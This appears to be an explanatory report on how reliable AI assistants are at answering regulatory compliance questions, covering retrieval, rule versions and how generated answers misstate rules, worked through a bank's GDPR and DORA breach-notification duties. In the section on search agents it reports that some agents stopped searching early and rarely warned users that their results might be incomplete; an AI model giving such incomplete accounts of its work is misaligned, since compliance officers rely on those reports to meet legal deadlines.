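# AI question answering over regulations: how reliable the answers are and how evaluation can mislead

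## What is regulatory question answering, and what would make an answer safe to rely on?

Regulatory question answering means working out what a set of rules requires in a particular situation and writing down the answer. Banks, insurers, hospitals and research institutes do it every day, mostly by hand. Financial firms still depend on specialist staff and commercial research tools for it, according to *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026). AI assistants can now do part of the work by searching the rules and writing an answer, usually with a citation.

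The person asking is typically a compliance officer, whose job is to keep the firm within the rules, or a colleague who would otherwise have telephoned one. A typical question, given in *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is what steps a firm must take when it suspects that a transaction involves money laundering. The officer uses the answer to decide whether to file a report, rewrite a procedure or block a payment, and may later have to justify the decision to a supervisor. The paper cites an estimate that American organisations, public and private, spent 292.1 billion hours complying with regulations between 1980 and 2020, about 3.2% of all working hours, so automating some of this work is attractive. But an answer that leaves out a required report could expose the firm to a penalty. The paper mentions that Canada's financial intelligence agency fined the Royal Bank of Canada C$7.5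 million for failing to report suspicious transactions.

### How rules are built

The basic unit of a rulebook is the obligation, a duty that a rule places on a named kind of person, with its conditions, deadline and exceptions. Rules can also prohibit or permit actions, and a single verb can distinguish a permission from a duty. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates technology risk in finance. In its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, a bank *shall* report a major incident but *may* report a mere threat.

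Definitions are easy to overlook because they often appear far from the duty they control. For example, DORA's reporting duty covers only a "major ICT-related incident" (ICT is information and communication technology). Under the definition in Springlex's annotated edition, *Reporting of major ICT-related incidents and voluntary notification of significant cyber threats*, an incident is major only if it has a high adverse impact on the systems that support the firm's critical or important functions. A reader who takes "major" in its everyday sense will report too much or too little.

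The answer to a regulatory question can also be spread across several texts. Article 19 of DORA requires three successive reports on a major incident but doesn't say within how many hours each is due. Article 20 leaves that to the European Commission, which set the hours in a separate act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), so someone who reads only DORA won't find the deadlines. There is also non-binding guidance, such as *Guidelines 9/2022* on data breaches from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Guidance has versions too. These guidelines are a slightly updated copy of an older set and differ in substance only on breaches at establishments outside the EU, so an outdated copy looks almost the same as the current one.

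*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) maps this kind of structure for the Korean rules on publicly funded research. The collection holds 12 documents and 718 articles in five tiers, from statute down to practitioner's manual. The paper sorts the links between articles by whether one article cites another, delegates a matter to a lower tier, fills in a delegated matter, defines a term, requires a form, or belongs to a larger unit. Readers can use these types to work out where to look next. For example, "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" means the answer continues in another document. A single compliance answer may have to combine a duty in the statute with conditions in the decree and a numerical threshold in a ministry's notice.

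Wording is a poor guide to which provision applies. Deußer and colleagues note that provisions in different chapters often share nearly identical language but differ in scope or exemptions. When they checked their test questions for duplicates, a similarity measure flagged 139 pairs of questions that turned out to concern separate obligations. For instance, stress tests for liquidity risk appear under several rules.

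### A worked case: the stolen customer data

A bank in an EU country discovers at nine on a Tuesday morning that an intruder has copied its customers' unencrypted names, addresses and account details. Whom must the bank notify, and by when?

Two EU laws supply most of the answer: DORA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data.

| Whom the bank must tell | Condition | Time limit | Rule |
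|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Any personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware | GDPR Art. 33 |
| The people whose data it is | The breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, and no exception applies | Without undue delay | GDPR Art. 34 |
| Financial supervisor: initial notification | The bank has classified the incident as major | As early as possible: within 4 hours of classification and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | DORA Art. 19; Reg. 2025/301 Art. 5 |
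| Financial supervisor: intermediate report | As above | Within 72 hours of submitting the initial notification; updates without undue delay, and in any case once normal activity has resumed | As above |
| Financial supervisor: final report | As above | Within one month of the intermediate report or its latest update | As above |
| Clients | The major incident affects their financial interests | Without undue delay, as soon as the bank becomes aware | DORA Art. 19(3) |

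Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, requires the bank to notify the authority unless it has a reason not to, and it has none here because the thief has unencrypted account details. If the bank takes longer than 72 hours, it must explain the delay. If the data was stolen from a supplier that processes it for the bank, the supplier must alert the bank without undue delay. The article's later paragraphs, in Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, let the bank send information in phases if it doesn't have everything at once, and require it to document every breach. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the notification for a cross-border breach goes to the lead authority.

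The threshold for telling the customers is higher. Under *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, the bank must write to them, in clear and plain language, only when the risk is likely to be high. The copy of the article published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, lists three exceptions. The bank need not write if encryption or a similar measure made the data unreadable, if later steps have removed the high risk, or if individual letters would take disproportionate effort, though it must then make a public announcement. The authority can also order the bank to write. Here account details are exposed and fraud is a real possibility, so the bank should expect to write.

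DORA also requires the bank to decide for itself whether a data theft is a *major* ICT-related incident. The theft counts as an ICT-related incident because the definition in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* covers unplanned events that compromise a firm's systems and harm the confidentiality of data. The criteria for a major incident are in Article 18 and include the number of clients affected, the data lost, the duration, the geographical spread and the economic impact. Another delegated regulation sets the thresholds. If the bank concludes that the incident is not major, it does not have to report it to the financial supervisor, but it still has its GDPR duties.

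If the bank classifies the incident as major at two on Tuesday afternoon, the initial notification is due by six that evening. If the bank files it at five, the intermediate report is due by five on Friday afternoon, whereas the GDPR notification is due by nine on Friday morning. Both limits are 72 hours, but they run from different events. If the bank had not classified the incident until seven on Wednesday morning, it would have had two hours to file the initial notification instead of four, because of the 24-hour limit. If it had not classified the incident until Thursday, after the 24 hours had run out, it would again have had four hours from classification.

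The weekend rule in Article 5 of the delegated regulation is also easy to get wrong. Paragraph 4 lets a firm whose deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday file by noon on the next working day. Paragraph 5 removes this extension for a bank's initial notification and intermediate report, so a bank can use it only for the final report. A bank that cannot meet a deadline must tell the supervisor before the deadline passes and explain why.

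An answer can also be wrong about who receives a report. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, still send their DORA reports to the national authority, which passes them to the ECB at once. Member states may also require copies for their cybersecurity response teams. Thomas Helbing, in *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, reads the EDPB's guidelines as meaning that a GDPR notification neither replaces other notifications nor is replaced by them. A bank's lawyers would also check national law, contracts and, for a listed bank, the rules on market disclosure.

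The deadline for notifying the data protection authority of a breach is still 72 hours, but anyone who looks these rules up in late 2026 will also find a proposed deadline of 96 hours. It comes from the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which would also require notification only for breaches likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). The governments of the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). In November, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stressed that no right or obligation had yet changed. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation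 Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations.

### How a RAG system produces an answer

A language model with no access to the rules answers from what it memorised in training. Deußer and colleagues warn that such a model may paraphrase provisions that do not exist or leave out binding conditions, and sounds equally confident either way. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever searches a set of documents for relevant passages, then a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from them.

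Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders split the documents into passages, short pieces of text that the system stores and retrieves whole. Each passage is usually one numbered provision. Deußer and colleagues worked with 40 rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. The rulebooks came to 13,705 passages, each labelled with its document and number. Splitting can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the two paragraphs on weekend deadlines become two passages, a system can find the extension and miss the sentence that says banks can't use it.

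Next the system builds an index of the words in each passage. The index usually also stores an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it. Deußer and colleagues combine word matching with embeddings and take the ten highest-ranked passages.

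A filter may then remove some of the ten passages. Their filter drops any passage that scores below 0.7 out of 1, and if the score falls by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next, it drops the rest of the list. It always keeps at least one passage. This keeps loosely related text away from the generator, but the bank's answer is spread across several legal acts, and a steep drop after the first good match could leave the generator with only GDPR Article 33.

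The system then combines the question, the remaining passages and an instruction into a prompt. Deußer and colleagues instruct the model to act as a regulatory compliance assistant and combine every obligation in the supplied passages into one coherent answer. A model that follows this instruction perfectly can still omit an obligation if the retriever missed the passage that contains it.

The generator then writes the answer. Deußer and colleagues used small models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, reasoning that many institutions cannot send confidential questions to an outside provider and must run models on their own hardware. These models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates don't represent those of a firm that can use a leading hosted model.

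Finally, attribution is the link between a claim in the answer and the provision cited for it. Many systems let the model write freely and add references at the end, which Ju and Lee blame for citations that do not match the claims. Their system instead makes the model fill in a form that lists the claims drawn from each rule under that rule's identifier. Every claim then has a cited source, but the rule may not support the claim, so someone still has to check the rule itself.

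### Faithful, correct and complete

An answer is faithful if the passages the system was given support every claim in it. It is correct if it states the law in force as it applies to the question, whatever the passages say. It is complete if it includes every obligation that applies to the case. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, as the bank's question shows.

Suppose the retriever returns the Digital Omnibus proposal from the document collection. The assistant writes that the bank must notify the data protection authority within 96 hours if the breach is likely to result in a high risk. This answer is faithful to the passage but wrong in law, and it doesn't mention notifying the financial supervisor or the customers.

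Now suppose the retriever returns only the provision on voluntary reports of cyber threats, and the model answers from its training data that the bank must notify the data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk. This is correct, but it leaves out most of the duties, and nothing in the retrieved text supports it, so the officer has no way to tell it from a made-up answer that reads just as well.

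An answer can also be complete without being correct or supported. For example, it could reproduce every row of the table, leaving out no duty, and then add that the bank must send its own copy to the ECB within 24 hours. That addition is false, and no passage supports it.

The answer most likely to hurt the bank is correct and cited but incomplete. It tells the bank to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours and cites Article 33, but it omits the duty to notify the financial supervisor within four hours. A careful officer who checks Article 33 will find that it supports the answer. Because this check covers only the duties the answer mentions, the officer doesn't discover the omission, and the bank misses the four-hour deadline.

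An answer that is safe to act on therefore has to be correct, complete, and attributed well enough for the officer to confirm what it states. It also has to deal with facts the question leaves out. The bank did not say whether it had classified the incident as major, and Ju and Lee observe that real questions often omit such details. A system therefore has to find every conditional branch and exception that might apply. It can set out the branches, ask for the missing fact, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the sources do not settle the question.

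Faithfulness is by far the easiest of the three properties to test, since it only requires comparing the answer with its source passages. Gokhan and colleagues ask that the passages support every sentence of the answer and contradict none, and that the answer cover every obligation in the passages. An assistant that retrieved only the Omnibus proposal could meet all three criteria while wrongly answering 96 hours. To catch that error, or the missing report to the supervisor, someone has to know what the law requires independently of what the system retrieved.

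## Does the system find every rule that applies, in the version in force?

When the retrieved text lacks the relevant provision, a model sometimes remembers the rule from its training, but a firm can't count on that. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on how to split legal documents for search, slightly overstates the problem when it argues that no generator can produce a correct answer without the provision in the retrieved text. In the bank's case, the retriever has to find at least GDPR Articles 33 and 34, DORA Articles 18 and 19, and Article 5 of the delegated regulation on deadlines, all in their current versions.

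### Searching by words and by meaning

Keyword search usually relies on a formula called BM25, which gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words earn more points than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose points because they are more likely to contain any given word. BM25 works well for exact terms such as rule numbers, but badly when the question and the rule use different words for the same thing, which is common in regulation according to *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (2025). For example, a search for "hacked customer records" may not return rules about a "personal data breach".

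Embeddings help with this because they can match texts that share no words. The retriever usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. But embeddings capture details poorly, so a 72-hour and a 96-hour deadline for the same report have almost the same embedding.

Many systems therefore combine the two scores, a method called score fusion. Deußer and colleagues first divide each passage's score from each method by that method's highest score for the question. They then add 80% of the embedding score to 20% of the BM25 score. Suppose one passage scores 1.0 on embeddings and 0.3 on BM25, and another scores 0.9 and 1.0. The totals are 0.86 and 0.92, so the second passage moves ahead because it contains the exact terms.

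Some systems add a reranker, a model that processes the question and one passage together and scores the pair. It is more likely than an embedding to detect that a passage concerns insurers when the question is about a bank. But it is slow, so systems run it only on a short list of candidates from the first search, and it can't recover a passage that the first search left out.

### Rules that sound alike

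None of these methods can tell two provisions apart if they differ only in text outside the passages. For example, a rulebook's chapter on banks and its chapter on insurers might both contain the sentence "The firm must notify the regulator within 24 hours." Once the system has split the chapters into passages, the two sentences get identical scores. *GraphCompliance* (2025) points out that a provision may take its scope from a parent clause, a definition, an exception or a cross-reference, and that a search for similar text can miss all of these.

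*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a standard RAG system searched 362 non-disclosure agreements and over 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong agreement. Rulebooks are less uniform than these contracts, but a firm that answers to several regulators will have many parallel rules that a system could confuse.

Deußer and colleagues tried to train an embedding model to make finer distinctions. They started from LegalBERT, a small model trained on legal text, and improved it in three stages:

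- **Entailment tuning.** They turned each training question into a statement, hid about 80% of its words, and trained the model to restore them with the help of the passage that answers the question. With so few words left, the model has to use the passage.
- **Contrastive tuning.** They took 16 questions at a time and trained the model to place each question closer to its own passage than to the other 15.
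- **Fusion with BM25**, as described above.

The results are for ObliQA, a set of questions about the Abu Dhabi rulebooks. Recall@10 is the share of relevant passages that appear among the first ten retrieved.

| Retriever | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT without further training | 0.256 |
| LegalBERT after entailment tuning | 0.495 |
| BM25 alone | 0.678 |
| LegalBERT after both kinds of tuning | 0.732 |
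| E5-large-v2, the best general-purpose embedding model tested | 0.758 |
| Tuned LegalBERT combined with BM25 | 0.774 |

LegalBERT's poor initial results show that legal vocabulary alone doesn't make a model good at search. BM25, which needs no training, does surprisingly well, perhaps partly because ObliQA's questions were written from the passages and so tend to share words with them.

The full system's lead over E5-large-v2 is only 0.016. It may be smaller in practice, because Deußer and colleagues chose how long to train by checking recall on the same validation questions they used for the reported results. The tuned model has about a third of E5-large-v2's parameters, which is useful to a firm that runs everything on its own hardware. A firm without that constraint could get nearly the same recall from a general model with no tuning.

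They also tried training on near misses, passages that resemble the right one but are not marked as answers, and recall fell. They attribute this to the fact that passages close in meaning to the marked answer are often also valid answers, so the training made the system rank good passages lower.

The same method reached 0.923 on questions about Australian law. Those questions typically name a case or a legal instrument and ask what it provides, whereas the Abu Dhabi questions ask what a certain kind of firm must do. The bank's question is the harder kind because the officer describes a theft and doesn't mention DORA.

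### Rules that depend on other rules

Most ObliQA questions have a single relevant passage, so the dataset is a weak test of questions whose answers are spread across several laws. Recall@10 can also overstate performance on those questions. If the retriever finds four of the bank's five articles, its recall is 80%, but the missing article may be the one with the four-hour deadline. Ju and Lee therefore also report full coverage@10, the share of questions for which every relevant provision is among the first ten retrieved. Full coverage drops quickly as the number of provisions grows. If a retriever had an 80% chance of finding each provision, independently of the others, it would find all five for only 33% of questions.

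Ju and Lee built a benchmark for such questions, RegOps-Bench, from the five tiers of Korean research-funding rules. Of its 231 questions, 56 come from a funding agency's official FAQ, and a language model wrote the other 175 as variations on them. Three of the 12 documents are decoys that use similar words but do not apply. The questions have four levels of difficulty. A level 1 question usually needs one article. A level 4 question contains a condition and also, for instance, spans more than one document or involves a sanction.

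Their own system, RefWalk, follows the citations between articles. It works like this:

1. A language model extracts the topic of the question and its conditions: who is acting, when, how much money is involved, and in what situation.
2. RefWalk writes three queries. One is the original question, one has only the topic and conditions, and one combines them.
3. An embedding search with the combined query fetches 50 candidates. RefWalk then follows links from candidates to the articles they cite, delegate to or fill in, and adds those articles at a reduced score.
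4. A reranker scores every candidate against all three queries, and each article keeps its best rank. Adding up the ranks would favour articles that do moderately well on all three, and could bury an exception that only one query finds.
5. RefWalk marks down passages from the practitioner's manual, so that a statute normally comes first.

Links between provisions can lead a system to one that shares hardly any words with the question, but RefWalk follows them for only one step. In the bank's case, Article 19 of DORA leads to Article 20, which leads to the delegated regulation that sets the deadlines. A system that found only Article 19 and followed links for one step would reach Article 20 but miss the deadlines. In RegOps-Bench, the citation chains at levels 3 and 4 average about three steps.

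| Level | Questions | Articles needed, on average | RefWalk's recall@10 | RefWalk's full coverage@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 1.3 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 81 | 2.2 | 73.3% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 45 | 5.7 | 44.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 57 | 6.1 | 43.4% | 10.5% |
| All | 231 | 3.7 | 63.8% | 45.9% |

At level 4, RefWalk found every relevant article for six of 57 questions, and plain embedding search did so for three. Across all levels, BM25 found every relevant article for 25.5% of questions, and embeddings with a reranker did so for 39.0%. When Ju and Lee added citation links to the embeddings and reranker, the share rose to 43.3%. Even with RefWalk, then, the generator is missing at least one relevant article for more than half the questions.

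Results in practice might be better than these figures suggest, for two reasons. The embedding model and reranker have only 0.6 billion parameters each, and larger ones would probably do better. The lists of required articles are also somewhat too long. Four practitioners checked 60 of the questions, and for 20% of those questions, at least two of the four thought the list included an unnecessary rule. RefWalk therefore loses marks for missing some unnecessary articles, though this probably doesn't explain most of the failures at level 4.

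Ju and Lee ran the same systems on 100 questions about HIPAA, the US rules on the privacy of health information. Recall@10 was at least 90% for every method, including 94% for BM25 and 99% for RefWalk. They attribute this to the flat structure of those rules, which refer to other documents far less often. A vendor's report of excellent retrieval on a flat rulebook is therefore very little evidence of how well its product would perform on DORA.

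RefWalk maps links by finding standard citation phrases, which Korean drafters use consistently. Other references have no such phrase. DORA's reporting duty, for example, uses the term "major ICT-related incident" without indicating that it is defined. In *ComplianceNLP* (2026), people who labeled regulatory texts by hand agreed least about cross-references, mainly because of implicit ones. If trained people disagree about where a link leads, software that looks for citation phrases will also miss some links.

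A cross-reference can also make the passage that contains the answer hard to find. *CRAwLeR*, a master's thesis (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), gives the example of a rule that entitles the police to have their costs reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Someone asks whose costs are reimbursed if an officer fails to complete training through their own fault. The rule contains the answer (the police), but only paragraph 4(1) mentions training or fault.

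One remedy is contextual retrieval, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Before a document is indexed, a language model reads all of it and writes a short note in front of each passage, typically 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) long. For the police rule, it would ideally write that paragraph 4(1) concerns officers who fail their training. In Anthropic's own tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, the notes reduced failures to retrieve the right passage by 35%, and by 67% when combined with BM25 and a reranker.

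Jalocha and Michelsen tried the method on Danish and Polish legal texts. The best recall@10 was 55% for Danish and 59% for Polish. They had removed questions that ordinary search could answer, so a normal mix would give higher figures. The main weakness was that the notes often failed to explain the reference well enough. Even when the right passage was in the top ten, the passage it referred to often ranked above it.

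### Rules that never reach the search

Sometimes a system misses a rule because the rule was not in the texts it searched. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. The reference answers came from a survey that government attorneys spend more than six months compiling.

The best tool was STARA, a research system that filters state codes by keyword and then has a language model examine each remaining provision. It correctly answered yes in 87% of the cases where the survey's answer was yes. Of its 69 misses, 24 came from two questions on which the states' wording varies widely, so the keyword filter sometimes removed the provision before the model could read it. Other misses occurred because the rule was in a regulation or an agency's policy, and STARA searched only statutes.

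Of the two commercial products, Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the positive cases. Westlaw AI found 91%, but half of its yes answers were wrong. An officer who sees only the answers can't tell whether the tool tends to miss positive cases or report false ones.

Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms and found that 135 were real provisions the attorneys had left out of the official survey. When a firm tests its assistant against its own list of obligations, some of the apparent errors will probably come from gaps in the list.

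### Agents that search repeatedly, and models that read everything

A system that searches only once can't recover if the search goes wrong. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, had this problem with an assistant for its regulatory filings. When the search missed a passage, the only remedy was to retrieve more text, which cost more and buried the useful passages among irrelevant ones.

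The company switched to a search agent, a language model that decides what to search for and when to stop. The agent reads about five passages at a time, rewords its query, and opens a whole document when the passages suggest it is worth reading. Complex tasks typically take 10 to 20 minutes. In the bank's case, an agent that read Article 20 of DORA could then search for the delegated regulation.

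*Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) found that agents were more accurate on general documents when they were given the outline of headings, whether they used keyword or embedding search. Regulations already have numbered chapters and articles, so their outlines are easy to supply.

The most worrying evidence about agents suggests that they stop searching too early. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked three agents to find every relevant document in ten large collections, three of which were legal, though none was a rulebook. The two agents that ran on OpenAI's Codex software found 63% and 70% of the relevant documents on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 82%. The models could recognise relevant documents well enough. Given a sample of only 100 documents, they scored 93% to 94% on a measure that combines recall with precision, but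 the best score on the full task was 64%.

The Codex agents mostly wrote keyword rules and read only a small part of each collection. Their recall fell from over 80% on a tenth of the documents to about 50% on all of them. They rarely warned the user that the list might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half the collection. These tasks often had hundreds of correct documents, whereas a compliance question may have five relevant articles, so the percentages don't apply to compliance questions. But the missing warning would matter just as much to a compliance officer, who needs to know what the agent didn't read.

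Claude Opus 5.5 searched more thoroughly, but it processed more than twice as many tokens as the collections contained. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a much weaker model that checked every document in turn. The weaker model found 81% of the relevant documents and used far fewer tokens. For a rulebook of moderate size, checking every document with a cheap model may be a better way to find all the duties than having a stronger model search for them.

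A firm could also give the model the whole rulebook at once. The Korean collection is about 478,000 tokens long, and some models accept a million, but models often overlook facts in very long inputs. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) reports that retrieved passages gave better results than full documents on NEPAQuAD, a set of questions about US environmental impact statements. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes the wider research as contradictory, with some work favouring long inputs when cost doesn't matter. Neither paper establishes how well the leading models of late 2026 would handle a full rulebook, so a firm would have to test this on its own rules.

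### Which version applies

A retriever can find the right article but return the wrong version of it, because rules change. A rule can also enter into force before it applies. DORA, for example, entered into force in January 2023 but has applied only since January 2025. A transitional provision may keep the old rule for events that happened before a change. An amendment may already be law but not apply until next year, or it may only be a proposal.

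Similarity search is particularly bad at telling versions apart. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, give the example of article 219 of the French tax code, which set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The article number stayed the same and the wording hardly changed, so the versions have nearly identical embeddings. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) argues that better embeddings will not solve this, and that the search must treat validity dates as strict conditions.

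Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions about French tax law as it stood on particular past dates. The models gave the right article and figure for 3.0% of the questions without retrieval, 2.7% with an index of current law only, and 98.3% with an index that held the old versions and selected them by date.

The two low figures are low because the researchers kept only questions that the models had failed from memory, and for all but one of these questions the current article no longer contained the answer. The high figure is more informative because it shows that models read the right version correctly once they have it. But the search was easier than it would often be in practice, because the questions stated the date and 84% of them mentioned the article number.

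*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) found the same pattern in German law, using short cases in which the date decides the outcome. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter in January 2025.

On 115 questions about legal changes that came after the models' training, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome 24% of the time from memory, 63% with web search, and up to 87% with retrieval that filtered provisions by date. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 40%, 47% and 83%. Even with the filter, the legal reasoning was fully correct only about half the time. Both models are now old, but newer models will have the same difficulty with changes that come after their own training.

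Web search was also less reliable for older cases. On questions that needed a past version of the law, answers about events before late October 2014 scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers about later events. Prior and colleagues suggest that web search favours recent pages and so returns current law. They cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which language models used to rerank passages moved them up the list when the researchers added a more recent date and changed nothing else.

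A date filter needs reliable dates, and these can be hard to get. France publishes every version of an article with its start and end dates. Germany has no official machine-readable collection of past versions, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) relied on law students, who recorded by hand when provisions of three Chinese laws were in force. Guidance may be harder still, because unless someone marks the EDPB's older guidelines on data breaches as replaced, the retriever may return either the old set or the new one.

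The text in force can also contain rules that no longer apply to new cases. Michigan's code still includes a formula for unemployment benefit that covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. When Afane and colleagues asked how Michigan calculates the benefit, STARA answered with that formula and even quoted the date limit. Checking that the article is current would not have caught this error, because the limit is inside the article.

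*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that a binding court or administrative decision can alter, suspend or end the effect of a provision without changing its text. The paper describes this as an unsolved problem for retrieval systems and recommends that they flag such changes for legal interpretation. An index of legislation would need links to those decisions, and someone would have to work out whom each decision affects and from when.

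The 72-hour deadline in the bank's case may be about to change, because the Digital Omnibus would extend it to 96 hours. Cymbler and colleagues call it "future-law leakage" when an answer applies a version of a law that is not yet in force, but they did not test for it. The Omnibus is still a proposal and has not even been adopted. If the index stores only publication dates, the proposal looks like the newest version of the rule, and a reranker that favours recent text may rank it above Article 33 of the GDPR.

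A safer index would record whether each document is a law, a proposal or guidance, and the dates it takes effect and stops applying. The retriever could then leave the Omnibus out when the officer asks what the bank must do today, and the assistant could mention separately that a change is under discussion. If the Omnibus becomes law, the index will need both deadlines. If a breach happens before the change but is discovered afterwards, the transitional provisions will determine which deadline applies, so the retriever will have to find those as well.

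## Why can an answer misstate a rule that the system has in front of it?

A generator writes its answer word by word instead of copying the rule. It chooses each word as a likely continuation of the question, the passages and the answer so far, and its training influences every choice. Nothing in this process checks the finished sentence against the provision, so the answer can be wrong even when the search has found the right passage. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) calls this a reasoning error, as opposed to a retrieval error, in which the right passage never reached the model.

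Article 33 of the GDPR is one of the best-known rules in the bank's case, but a model could still misstate it in at least six ways.

| Distortion | What the answer might state | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A dropped condition | The bank has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. | The bank must notify without undue delay. If it can notify on Tuesday, it can't wait until Friday. |
| "Must" becomes "may" | A bank that notifies late may give reasons for the delay. | It must give reasons. |
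| The wrong duty-holder | If a supplier lost the data, the supplier must notify the authority. | The supplier must alert the bank, and the bank must notify the authority. |
| Two rules merged | The bank must notify the authority within 72 hours of its initial notification to the financial supervisor. | That starting point belongs to DORA's intermediate report. Under Article 33, time runs from when the bank becomes aware of the breach. |
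| A gap filled from memory | The bank must use the authority's online form. | Article 33 prescribes no form. The claim may be true in some countries, but the passage doesn't support it. |
| A false premise accepted | The officer asks when the notification is due now that the deadline is 96 hours. The assistant answers: nine on Saturday morning. | The deadline is still 72 hours, so the notification is due by nine on Friday morning. |

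Most of these answers share nearly all their words with Article 33, so an officer who only glances at the article could easily accept them.

### Lost exceptions

An answer can state a general rule but leave out an exception, with no sign that anything is missing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "silent scope omission" in *From Statute to Control Flow*. Their benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 items from Chinese law, US tax law, the GDPR and company policies. The model gets the full text of a provision and has to turn it into a tree that shows who must do what and under which conditions. It must attach every exception to the rule it limits and tie each part of the tree to exact words in the text.

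On the Chinese provisions, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered between 55% and 64% of the exceptions. They were much worse at attaching each part in the right place, scoring 0.21 to 0.25 out of 1, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.07 when an exception had an exception of its own.

These models are about a year old, and the task is harder than answering a question. Even the legally trained annotators, working independently on the complex provisions, initially agreed exactly on the attachments only 66% of the time. So the scores are weak evidence of how often an ordinary answer would be wrong, but they suggest that models are better at finding an exception than at working out what it modifies.

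A system's reading of a provision can also change with the language. Chen and colleagues compared the trees that models produced for 500 Chinese provisions with those for the official English translations. For the best model, agreement between the two versions averaged 0.38 out of 1. EU law exists in 24 languages, so a bank that works in two of them could get two different readings of the same article.

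The weekend extension for DORA reports is an exception to the usual deadlines, and it has its own exception for banks. If a model left out the exception for banks, its answer would wrongly allow a bank to file an intermediate report due on Saturday as late as noon on Monday.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules with this structure. They work for Aethis, which builds a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in the result. In March 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full text of an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and it got 7 of 68 cases wrong. They reran each of the seven ten times, and none of the 70 attempts was correct. Asking the same question twice and comparing the answers would not have exposed these errors.

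A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four, but it also produced 20 wrongful approvals. By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model had no new name or version number. A model that can improve without notice can presumably also get worse, so a firm can't assume that last month's test results still hold.

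### Small changes of wording

Other distortions change only a word or two. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, sorted 25 claims that the retrieved documents did not support by type of error. In one type, "shall not" became "may not", which a reader can take to mean "might not". Two claims confused who was responsible for something. For example, one gave an applicant a responsibility that the document gives to a government commission. In another case, the model took a section number from the page header and attached it to the wrong rule. The sample is too small to show how common each error is.

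Converting rules into a fixed format can cause similar errors. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a system that turns policies into machine-readable rules and sometimes blurs "may", "should" and "shall" because its categories are too coarse. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) gives an example where permission to close a complaint became a duty to close it. This happened with an early prompt but not with later ones, so better prompts can prevent some of these errors.

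The same paper found models joining conditions with "and" where the law has "or". Under Article 34 of the GDPR, any one of three exceptions frees the bank from writing to its customers. If the bank followed an answer that joined them with "and", it would write to customers even when encryption had made the stolen data unreadable.

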